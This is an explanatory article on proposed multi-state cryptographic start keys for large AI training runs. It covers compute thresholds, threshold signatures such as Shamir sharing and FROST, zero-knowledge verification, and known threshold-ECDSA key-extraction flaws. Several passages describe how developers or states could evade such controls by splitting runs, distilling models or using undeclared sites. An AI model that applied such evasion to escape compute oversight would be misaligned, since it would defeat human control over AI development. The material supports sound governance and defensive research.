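# Requiring keys from several states to start a large AI training run: threshold cryptography and multiparty authorization

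## What a shared start key for AI training is, and who has proposed it

A shared start key is a proposed international control on artificial intelligence (AI) under which a very large training run could begin only after several states had approved it with cryptographic keys. Without that approval, the chips would stay idle or run very slowly. Nobody has built such a system. The published proposals run to a page at most, sometimes only a paragraph in a much longer work, and leave most of the design unspecified.

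### Training runs, chips and signatures

A developer makes a modern AI model by passing large amounts of data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until it does its tasks well. This process, called a training run, consists of a vast number of simple calculations on decimal numbers. A run's size is usually measured by the total number of these floating-point operations, or FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure for GPT-2.

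Runs of that size need thousands of AI chips, high-end processors made for data centres, wired together into a cluster that works as one machine. Proposals for control therefore often focus on chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that use a lot of power and come from a few companies.

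The cryptographic part of the idea is the digital signature. A computer generates a pair of long numbers, a secret key and a public key. The owner keeps the secret key private and publishes the public key. To sign a message, the owner uses the message and the secret key to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature came from the matching secret key and that nobody has altered the message since.

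A chip can be locked by building the public key into it, along with a circuit that runs this check before the chip starts work. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already does something similar when it starts up, verifying the signature on its own built-in software (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). A start key would extend the check from the chip's software to the job its owner wants to run. The message would describe one declared training run, and a valid signature on it would authorize that run.

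If one government held the secret key, it alone would decide whether a training run could start. In a shared scheme, n states hold the key jointly and any m of them can use it, which is called an m-of-n rule. The mathematics of signing is sound and in daily use. The lock on the chips is doubtful, because the state where the chips are located, the host state, physically controls them. Even if it cannot forge a signature, it may try to remove the circuit that checks for one.

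### From shared passwords to signatures by governments

Critch and Krueger (2020) describe an early version, which they call "shareable execution control", in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Their simplest case is a computer that will not run a program until several users have entered their passwords. If two institutes each worry about the risks the other might take with a new technology, each could give the other some control over its own use of it. Critch and Krueger suspected that cryptography alone might not satisfy the parties, given general worries about computer security, and suggested physically dividing the system's components among them.

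They also warned that the parties could halt the system so often that sharing it would be pointless, or that a malicious actor could get hold of the shutdown mechanism and threaten a society that had come to depend on the system. Both risks also apply to a start key. But the parties in their sketch are institutes rather than states, and the sketch deals mainly with operating an AI system. It includes no size threshold and no lock on the chips.

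*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a related idea, "shared model governance", in which training or use goes ahead only if all parties agree. One way to do this is to give each party a different part of the model's weights, so that none of them has a working model alone. This needs no special lock on the chip, but every party has to take part in the computation, and outsiders get no say over what the group trains. With a start key, the developer keeps the whole model, and the requirement could in principle bind even developers who never wanted partners.

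Sastry and colleagues applied the idea to chips and training runs. They would split control of a "start switch" among several parties, or give it to a governing third party, with digital "votes" and "vetoes" over the use of large amounts of computing power. Chips would process a job only after all parties had signed it. The switch would apply to the riskiest training runs and to inference, which means running a finished model. Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that requires more than one authorized person to unlock a nuclear weapon.

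Sastry and colleagues devote much of their page on the subject to arguments against the proposal. Shared control makes it harder for one actor to do something that harms everyone, but it also gives great power to each party with a veto, and they cite cases in which well-meant veto rights blocked the progress they were meant to promote. Voters also need to know what they are voting on, but the details of a run may be commercial secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. They mention regulators, independent auditors and an international body as signatories, but do not work through the case of rival states using keys to restrain each other. They call the whole mechanism speculative and say that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

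Seven months later Belfield, one of that report's main authors, proposed a treaty that included the idea. His "Secure Chips Agreement" is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and would start with the states that dominate advanced chip production, which are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They might require new chips to have features such as multiparty control, under which chips begin a frontier run only after "all parties" have cryptographically approved the workload. Belfield compares this to "distributing a veto".

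Belfield's stated purpose for it is fairly modest: a smuggled chip is of little use if nobody will approve its work. He does not name the parties, and who they are matters a great deal. All five producers are allies, and he thinks a joint American-Chinese project to build frontier AI is neither feasible nor desirable. A veto shared among allies keeps chips away from outsiders, but it does not reassure a rival about what the allies themselves are training.

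*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) names governments as possible signatories. It is the first of three reports on a design called flexHEG, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, that checks the AI chip's work against agreed rules. A rule could require a time-limited licence for very large runs, or a separate signature for a particular run. It could accept a signature from any one of a set of governments, or require signatures from a majority or all of them.

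Petrie and colleagues spend only two sentences on whether a run should need approval from one government, a majority or all of them, yet this choice determines how easily a run can be approved or blocked. If any one government can approve a run, a developer has to persuade only one, whereas a unanimity rule lets any government block it. Of these options, only a majority rule requires broad consent while still letting a run go ahead over an objection. They treat approval by several states as a fallback if milder measures fail to calm a race between powers. They do not say which governments would sign, or what a developer could do if one of them never replied.

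### How far the engineering has got

Ansari reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026 and graded twenty hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-point scale, from "currently deployable" down to "speculative". Multiparty control of training runs got the lowest grade, which Ansari reserves for concepts with no clear path to implementation. Ansari says that no prototype exists and lists four open questions: how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, how to choose the signatories, and how long the approval step would delay the start of training.

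Delay looks like the easiest of these questions. Waiting one day adds about 1% to a three-month run, though leaving a very large cluster idle for a day is expensive. A signatory that never responds is a much more serious problem, because its silence works as a veto if every signatory must approve.

Ansari gives a higher grade, by a step or more, to a simpler mechanism, a licence that a single authority issues and periodically renews. That licence needs research and development to withstand a hostile state, but a weaker version could build on commercial hardware in the near term. Checking several signatures is not much more work for a circuit than checking one, so the extra difficulty of the shared scheme lies largely in organizing the states and looking after their keys. The shared scheme also has every weakness of the single-authority licence.

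Ansari graded published work and ran no tests, so the rating cannot reflect anything a government or chip company has built in secret. Petrie and colleagues are more hopeful about the hardware and are confident that some variant of flexHEG is feasible, though they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. That compromise might be acceptable for a cooperative company, but it is much harder to accept when a state has a motive to break the lock.

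### The politics in December 2026

Based on public reporting up to the start of December 2026, no government appears to have proposed that several states jointly authorize training runs. The United States and China have started to talk about other AI issues. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House had announced a dialogue with China in September on the technology's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The White House also announced a channel for communicating about incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

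Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made by AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The American broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026) in *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, reported that Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Even a firm agreement would cover the use of force and not the training of AI.

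After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*), but VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent described China as trying to build its own chip industry. A start key restricts only chips that have the lock, so two rivals with separate chip industries would have to agree on the lock as well as on the votes.

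The nearest thing to official authorization of training is a US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process, and would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence. Press accounts differ on what would follow the pause. The Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes federal approval before deployment. Scripps News (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, adds a federal charter for companies that build advanced AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit to work on advanced AI. In all three accounts, the US government alone would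 decide. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress in September. Wilkins reports that it is gaining support ahead of an incoming Democratic majority, though moderates may not back it.

### An example: seven states and one training run

Suppose seven states each hold one key. Three of the states belong to bloc A, three to its rival, bloc B, and one to neither. A training run above 10^26 FLOP needs approval from any five of the seven, a 5-of-7 rule. These figures are illustrative, though Belfield wrote in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP had emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny.

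A developer wants to use 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, meaning the speed it sustains on the training job and not its advertised maximum. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the run comes to

100,000 × 4×10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP,

about three times the threshold and some fifteen times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Without a lock, the cluster would pass 10^26 on its 29th day. With one, the developer first has to find five signatures, and since either bloc together with the neutral state musters only four, at least one of them must come from each side.

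## Deciding which runs need authorization and what a request must say

Developers subject to a shared start key need to know before a training run begins whether it requires approval. The run's size is available in advance, but the most natural test, how dangerous the finished model is, can't be used because the model does not exist yet.

### Total compute or cluster size

The rule could set a threshold for a run's total FLOP, the size of the cluster, or both. Total FLOP better reflects what model a run can produce, since a small cluster running for a year can train the same model as a large one running for a month. But an inspector cannot measure total FLOP by walking through a data centre. Counting chips is easier, though a limit on chips also covers clusters that only run finished models or forecast the weather.

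The European Union and the United States have both used compute thresholds, but neither required developers to get permission before training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties (European Commission, 2025). The Commission can also designate models on other criteria. It uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide which models count as general-purpose (European Commission, 2025). A 2023 US executive order, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It also required cloud companies to report clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second.

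The strictest limits are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose *Summary* (2026) gives catastrophe as the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. The example run of 3.1×10^26 FLOP is about 300 times the limit, so it would be banned regardless of how many states signed the request.

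Scher and colleagues would also require any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips to be housed in a monitored facility. At the example cluster's assumed speed of 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second per chip, 16 unmonitored chips would need about five years to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP. They would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, so a developer could pass it unobserved.

A start-key system can use both measures: total FLOP to determine who needs approval, and cluster size to determine which chips need locks or inspectors. A cluster limit must also state whether it refers to advertised or sustained speed. If the example's chips sustain 40% of their advertised maximum, the cluster has a sustained speed of 4×10^19 FLOP per second and an advertised speed of 10^20, which is exactly the figure in the American order.

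### What counts as one run

Developers rarely make a model in one continuous computation. Pre-training, in which the network learns to predict enormous amounts of text, comes first and usually takes the most compute. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on chosen examples. Some of the training text may be synthetic, or written by a model. In distillation, a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an older, usually larger one.

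PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers must add together the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The law firm Freshfields explains that the European Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large pre-training run onwards, unless someone else significantly modifies it.

A start key could use the same count with two changes. Approval has to come before the work, so a developer should need it for any job that would take the model's total over the threshold. If pre-training took 8×10^25 FLOP and the developer plans another 3×10^25 of reinforcement learning, the second stage needs approval under a 10^26 rule, even though it is below the threshold by itself. The total should also carry over when the weights change owners. If it reset to zero, two companies under common control could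 pass a model back and forth to avoid ever needing approval.

Once a model is over the threshold, every later fine-tune is over it too, and asking seven states to approve each one would be impractical. The rule therefore needs to allow some further training without new approval, for example up to 5% of the authorized total. This limit has to apply to all later work combined, because twenty separate jobs of 5% would double the model's compute.

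Distillation is harder to handle. Suppose a teacher model took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, and a student is trained on text the teacher wrote. Writing the text took 10^24 FLOP, and training the student takes 5×10^24. If the teacher's training compute counts toward the student's total, the student is far over the threshold. If it does not, the total is 6×10^24 and the student needs no approval, although it may have much of the teacher's ability. Counting the teacher's compute seems right when one developer owns both models. This would be very hard to enforce against an outsider who collected the teacher's answers through a public website, so some distilled models would probably escape any rule based on compute.

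### Splitting a run to stay below the threshold

A tenth of the example cluster would take about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with 29 days for the whole cluster, so a limit on cluster size alone would only slow down a patient developer.

A limit on each separate job would be even weaker. The developer could declare the 90-day run as four jobs of 22.5 days, each of 7.8×10^25 FLOP, and load the weights saved at the end of one job at the start of the next. It would get the same model on the same date without asking anyone. The rule has to add up related jobs. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the FLOP of successive jobs and L is the threshold, the developer needs approval before job k whenever

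c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ > L.

The total after two of the four jobs would be 1.56×10^26, so the second job could not start without signatures. Jobs are related when weights or generated training data pass from one to the next. Adding up everything a company trains would go too far, because a company with fifty unrelated small models would then need approval for the fifty-first.

A developer can also split a run across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that advances in distributed training may allow several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each to carry out one large run. They expect a state evading a ban to do something like this covertly. Twenty sites of that size would hold as many chips as the example cluster.

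One remedy is to count chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). At the example's speed, 10^26 FLOP is about 69 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. A customer could still spread the work over several companies, so the companies would have to report to a common register. Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre account for enough of its chips' time that the remaining unverified chip-hours would be too few for a forbidden run. Both methods assume that the states know where the chips are, and that chips or inspectors can detect undeclared work.

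### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Compute is becoming a weaker proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.1×10^25 in two years and 10^24 in a little over four. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut compute needs about sevenfold by itself. A rule requiring start keys at 10^26 FLOP would not have covered some near-frontier models that existed by late 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4×10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5×10^24.

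The largest developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to the news service MLex. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would let developers rebut the presumption of risk. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

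The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's plans for the year. The EU amended the AI Act in July, but the threshold appears to be unchanged, and Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* reports that the rules for the largest models continue as planned. If a single body with the power to act takes this long, seven states from rival blocs are unlikely to be quicker, so they would do better to agree on a timetable for revisions at the start.

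Scher and colleagues accept that compute is becoming a weaker proxy for capability, so their treaty would ban research into more efficient training methods, and inspectors would check that permitted runs use only approved ones. They think the ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without the ban, states would have to cut the threshold to a third of its level every year, until consumer computers became dangerous.

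The same arithmetic applies to a start key without research limits, but a more modest case for one remains. Efficient methods help large runs as well as small ones, so developers with the most compute should usually reach new abilities first. Approving their runs would give states some warning of what smaller runs could do a few years later, though no control over those smaller runs.

### What a request must contain

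None of the start-key proposals described so far includes a request form. The fields below follow from the definition of a run, and some are adapted from *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. In their design, a developer publishes a cap on total FLOP and hashes of its plans before training starts. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work out the file from the hash.

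| Field | Entry for the example run | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and host state | A named company and the state where the chips stand | Somebody must answer for a breach and let inspectors in |
| Chip identities | 100,000 chips and a list of spares | The approval should not work on another cluster |
| History of the model | Hash of the starting weights, and FLOP already used | States can add up related jobs |
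| Compute budget | 3.3×10^26 FLOP, including 6% for repeated work | The run cannot grow after approval |
| Start and expiry | 120 days from a fixed date | The developer cannot save an approval for later |
| Hashes of code, configuration and data | One hash for each | The run must match the plan that the states reviewed |
| Safety evidence | Tests of earlier models, a plan for tests during training, security measures | The states need grounds for a decision |
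| Serial number | A number never used before | The developer cannot use one approval for two runs |

A request must state both the budget and the expiry date. With only the expiry date, the cluster could run at full speed for 120 days and do 4.1×10^26 FLOP, a quarter more than the budget allows. Without an expiry date, a developer could wait two years and use the same FLOP with much better methods.

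Hashing the code causes a problem because engineers fix faults during a run, and every fix changes the hash. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by hashing a structured description of one training step, including the network's layers, the numerical precision and how the data is loaded. Engineers could then correct a fault without fresh approval if the described step stayed the same. A rival might guess a secret configuration by hashing likely candidates and comparing the results with the developer's hash, so the developer should add a secret random number to the file before hashing it.

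The safety evidence is the weakest part of the form because it can only come from earlier or smaller models. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states might ideally approve development on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, but they use compute thresholds as a stand-in because AI safety is still poorly understood. The key-holding states would face the same problem with every request, since they could learn how large a run is and who is responsible for it, but much less about what the model will be able to do.

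### What the key-holding states may see

The example run needs at least one signature from the rival bloc, and that signatory will want to know what the developer is training. The answer may reveal a military purpose as well as the commercial secrets that Sastry and colleagues worried about. Even the bare form shows a rival the size, location and timing of the planned run.

The easiest option is a confidential summary by the developer, which states could start using at once. It is still self-reporting, which Ansari identifies as the weakness of existing compute rules. Including hashes of the files in the request makes lying riskier, because inspectors who later obtain the files can check them against the hashes, but by then the training may be over.

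A jointly trusted review team, with members from both blocs and the neutral state, could read the plans in a secure room and report only agreed findings, for example that the compute budget fits the configuration. The team might also run the first steps of training on a small cluster that both sides guard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists such clusters among what states still need to build, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

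Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. This makes a team the most realistic near-term option, but its engineers cannot forget a rival's training plan once they have read it. Secure chips could limit the exposure by running only code that both sides have approved and returning only the results, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

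With zero-knowledge proofs, nobody outside the company would need to read the plan, but the proofs have been too expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that puts the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training. They claim that their own design would add only about 2 to 10%, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run.

In this design, the developer's chips hash intermediate results at every step, while the inspectors' device hashes the traffic between machines. The inspectors then choose steps at random. The developer repeats those calculations and proves that the results match the published hashes, without revealing the numbers. Each proof also includes a running total of FLOP, so the inspectors can check whether the run is within its cap.

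Much of the saving comes from checking only a sample of the training steps. If a developer falsified 1% of the steps and inspectors checked 1,000, the chance that they would miss every false step is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. With the same number of checks, they would miss a single false step in a run of a million 999 times out of 1,000. Sampling seems good enough for enforcing a FLOP cap, since nobody can exceed the cap by much in a single step, but it is poor protection against a small, deliberate change to the model.

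All of this is still a proposal. The 2–10% is an estimate for a large model, and it leaves out the overhead of a common method of dividing calculations among chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the part of a training step that calculates how to change the weights. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model using the arithmetic that chips actually perform, and a fundamental obstacle to doing so would force a redesign. Random hardware errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a large run, can also look like cheating.

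The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. The first two gaps matter especially for a start key, because a developer could move compute into reinforcement learning or split a run between sites. A proof about a declared run would also not cover chips the developer never declared. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared computing as a separate problem that would require states to account for known data centres and search for hidden ones.

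## Splitting the key: secret sharing, threshold signatures and separate signatures

Once a developer has filed a request, the key-holding states must approve it in a form that a chip can check. Under the example's 5-of-7 rule, the most obvious method is for each state to sign the request with its own key and for the chip to count the signatures. The states could instead share one key, so that any five of them can together produce a single signature. They could also keep something the run needs encrypted and jointly decrypt it when they agree. Counting signatures requires no new mathematics, but the other two methods depend on dividing a secret among parties who do not trust each other.

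### Shamir's secret sharing

An old puzzle asks how eleven scientists can lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five must face at least one lock that none of its members can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, began with this puzzle and found a much neater solution. (For the example's 5-of-7 rule, the padlock method would take 35 locks, with 15 keys for each state.)

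Shamir's method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three points a parabola, and in general k points determine a curve whose highest power of x is k−1. To share a secret under a 3-of-5 rule, a dealer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, then gives each of five states one other point on it. Any three states can reconstruct the parabola and read off the secret.

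The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a prime number, written "mod p". Real systems use a huge prime, but 17 is enough for a toy example. Let the secret be 7, and suppose the dealer randomly picks 4 and 2 as the other coefficients:

f(x) = 7 + 4x + 2x² (mod 17)

State 1 receives f(1) = 13. State 2 receives 6, the remainder when 7 + 8 + 8 = 23 is divided by 17. States 3, 4 and 5 receive 3, 4 and 9.

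Now suppose states 1, 3 and 5 want to recover the secret. Each multiplies its share by a weight that depends only on which states are taking part. State i's weight is the product of j/(j−i) over the other participating states j, so state 1's weight is 3/2 × 5/4 = 15/8. Modulo 17, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 15, because 8 × 15 = 120 leaves 1. The weight is therefore 15 × 15 = 225, which leaves 4. The same calculation gives 3 for state 3 and 11 for state 5. Adding the weighted shares gives

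4·13 + 3·3 + 11·9 = 160, which leaves 7.

States 1 and 3 cannot recover the secret on their own. Their two shares contribute 52 + 9 = 61, which is 10 modulo 17, so they know only that the secret is 10 + 11y modulo 17, where y is state 5's share. If y were 8, the secret would be 13. If y were 9, it would be 7, and if y were 10, it would be 1. As y goes from 0 to 16, every possible secret appears exactly once, so the two shares rule out none of them.

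In the toy example, a blind guess would be right one time in 17, but a real signing key is a number of about 76 digits. An attacker can test guesses against the matching public key, so even though the shares themselves reveal nothing about the signing key, it is only as safe as the signature scheme it belongs to.

Each share is at most as long as the secret. One holder can have several shares, and so several votes. Shamir thought such schemes ideal for "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", which fits the seven states well.

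### Why the states should not rebuild the key

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share. The signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and later destroys the copy. The machine holds no secrets between uses, so Shamir saw no need to protect it against inspection.

While it is signing, however, the machine holds the whole key. A company can accept this because it owns the machine. The seven states would have to put their machine somewhere, and any state that managed to hide a copying program in it would get the key. That state could then approve its own training runs without the others for as long as chips accepted the matching public key, and the other six could not tell its signatures from genuine ones.

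The dealer who creates the shares poses the same danger, because the dealer knows the secret from the start. States can avoid needing a dealer by using distributed key generation, a protocol in which they create a shared key that none of them ever holds whole. Shoup (2025) describes a simple building block for it that should run acceptably for groups of up to about 13. The states also need a way to sign without combining their shares.

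### From Schnorr signatures to FROST

A threshold signature is an ordinary-looking signature that enough share holders make jointly while each keeps its share to itself. It is easiest to build from the Schnorr signature, whose central equation is

s = r + c·x.

Here x is the secret key and r is a random number that the signer uses once. The signer publishes R, a disguised version of r, and hashes R together with the public key and the message to get the number c. The signature is the pair (R, s). Because r is random and secret, s does not reveal x.

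The toy key x = 7 can produce a complete signature. The disguise raises 8 to a power and keeps the remainder after division by 103. The remainders repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents work modulo 17. The public key is 8⁷, which leaves 72. If the signer picks r = 5, then R is 8⁵, which leaves 14. If the hash is c = 6, then s = 5 + 6·7 = 47, which is 13 modulo 17.

A chip can check this without knowing 5 or 7. It computes 8¹³ and gets 30. It also computes R times the public key to the power c, which is 14 × 72⁶, and gets 30 again. The two match because 8 to the power r + c·x equals 8ʳ × (8ˣ)ᶜ. To forge signatures, an attacker would have to work out 7 from 72. That takes at most 17 tries with numbers this small, but nobody knows how to do it on an ordinary computer with full-size numbers. Real systems use points on an elliptic curve instead of powers of 8, but the equation is the same.

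The equation is also easy to split. The secret x is a weighted sum of shares, so each state can compute its own part of c·x and add a one-time value of its own. With states 1, 3 and 5 signing and c = 6, the parts are:

| State | Key share | Weight | One-time value | Contribution (mod 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 2 + 6·4·13, leaving 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 + 6·3·3, leaving 11 |
| 5 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 + 6·11·9, leaving 11 |

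The contributions add up to 30, which is 13 modulo 17. This is the same value of s as before, and no one ever computed the secret 7.

FROST is the best-known full protocol of this kind. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) set it out for the Internet Research Task Force in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, published as RFC 9591, which is a specification but not a standard. A coordinator passes the messages around but learns no secrets, so even a dishonest coordinator cannot forge a signature, though it can block one. The states can also do without a coordinator and send all the messages directly to each other.

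In round one, each participating state picks two random one-time values, d and e, and sends out their disguised versions. In round two, each state receives the message and the full list of disguised values. It should check that the message is a request it really means to approve. It then computes c and returns

sᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + c·λᵢ·xᵢ,

where xᵢ is its key share and λᵢ is its weight. The coordinator adds the contributions together and checks the finished signature against the group's public key.

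The extra number ρᵢ comes from hashing the message with the whole list of disguised values. It ties each contribution to one message and one set of signers. Earlier threshold versions of Schnorr lacked this protection, so a dishonest participant could forge a signature by combining pieces from several signing sessions.

States must never use a one-time value twice. In the toy example, suppose the signer uses r = 5 again for a second message whose hash gives c = 2. The second signature has s = 5 + 2·7 = 19, which leaves 2 after division by 17. Subtracting the second signature from the first cancels r and gives 11 = 4x, so anyone who sees both signatures can work out that x is 7. In FROST, each state has two one-time values, and three contributions that reuse the same pair reveal that state's key share.

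Connolly and colleagues require signers to delete the values after use. They also forbid calculating them from the message, which is how the common signature scheme Ed25519 produces its own. Even a careful state could break the deletion rule by accident, for instance by restoring its signing computer from a backup made between the two rounds.

One malformed contribution makes the whole signature invalid, but the coordinator can check each contribution separately and identify which state sent the bad one. The states can then try again with a different group of five. A finished FROST signature passes the same check as a signature from a single signer, so a chip needs no special circuit for it.

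### Threshold ECDSA and its security flaws

A start-key system may have to use ECDSA, a less convenient signature scheme. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across an AI chip, each of which disables part of the chip unless it has a fresh licence. Petrie, who is also first author of the flexHEG report, chose ECDSA for the main design because it has been tested extensively and a circuit that checks its signatures fits in fewer than 9,000 logic gates.

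ECDSA is much harder to share than Schnorr. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, give its signing equation, which is essentially

s = (e + r·d) / k.

Here d is the secret key, k is the secret one-time value, e comes from the message and r comes from the public version of k. In Schnorr, the signers only have to add up their parts. In ECDSA, they have to multiply the secret key by the inverse of the one-time value while both are split among the states. Each state's piece of the key must be multiplied by every other state's piece of the inverse, without any state revealing its pieces. Protocols do this with extra encryption and with proofs that each participant has sent properly formed numbers.

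Between 2020 and 2023, security researchers found serious flaws in several threshold ECDSA libraries and products, mostly ones that protect cryptocurrency. In the worst cases, a single dishonest participant could extract the entire private key by sending malformed numbers and studying the replies. Some of the software omitted or weakened a check that the protocol needed. Developers released fixes, but the flaws damaged trust in more than the affected products. Many of the protocols had mathematical proofs of security, but these gave little assurance about the programs companies were running.

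This is a worrying precedent for the seven states. Cryptocurrency companies mostly worry about a hacker taking over one of their computers, whereas each state has to assume that some other signers may be trying to cheat. A flaw of this kind would quietly turn a 5-of-7 rule into a 1-of-7 rule. States could reduce the risk by using FROST, which has simpler mathematics, and by having each bloc write and audit its own version of the software. But FROST makes Schnorr signatures, which a chip built to check only ECDSA would reject.

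### Quantum computers and NIST's threshold project

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the secret key from the public key in Schnorr, FROST and ECDSA, and whoever controlled the computer could then sign anything without any key shares. Nobody has built such a computer yet, but Petrie's design fixes the public keys in the chip's circuits, so nobody could replace them if one appeared.

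Petrie's calculations assume that a chip needs licences for five years. A chip that went on sale in 2030 could still be in use in 2035, the year by which NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, plans to disallow signatures that quantum computers could break. Brandão and Peralta add that it may remain possible to use hybrids, which combine an older scheme with a quantum-resistant one and stay secure as long as either scheme does. Petrie similarly recommends that some of a chip's security blocks be quantum-resistant.

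ML-DSA is NIST's main quantum-resistant signature standard. According to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), its signatures are 2,420, 3,309 or 4,627 bytes long, depending on the security level, compared with 64 for Ed25519. Their fixed length suits a circuit, as does the fact that checking them takes only whole-number arithmetic. But ML-DSA signing is difficult to share among several signers.

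ML-DSA's signing equation, z = y + c·s₁, looks like Schnorr's, but its symbols stand for long lists of numbers, and the scheme is secure only if those numbers stay within certain limits. A signer therefore tests each attempt and starts again if it fails, because publishing a failed attempt could leak information about the key. Brandão and Peralta give an average of about four or five attempts per signature. A single computer can easily handle this, but one of the tests depends on a second secret, which the states would also hold in pieces, so they would have to run that test jointly. In *TALUS*, Kao (2026) identifies this joint test as the reason earlier threshold versions of standard ML-DSA need many rounds of messages.

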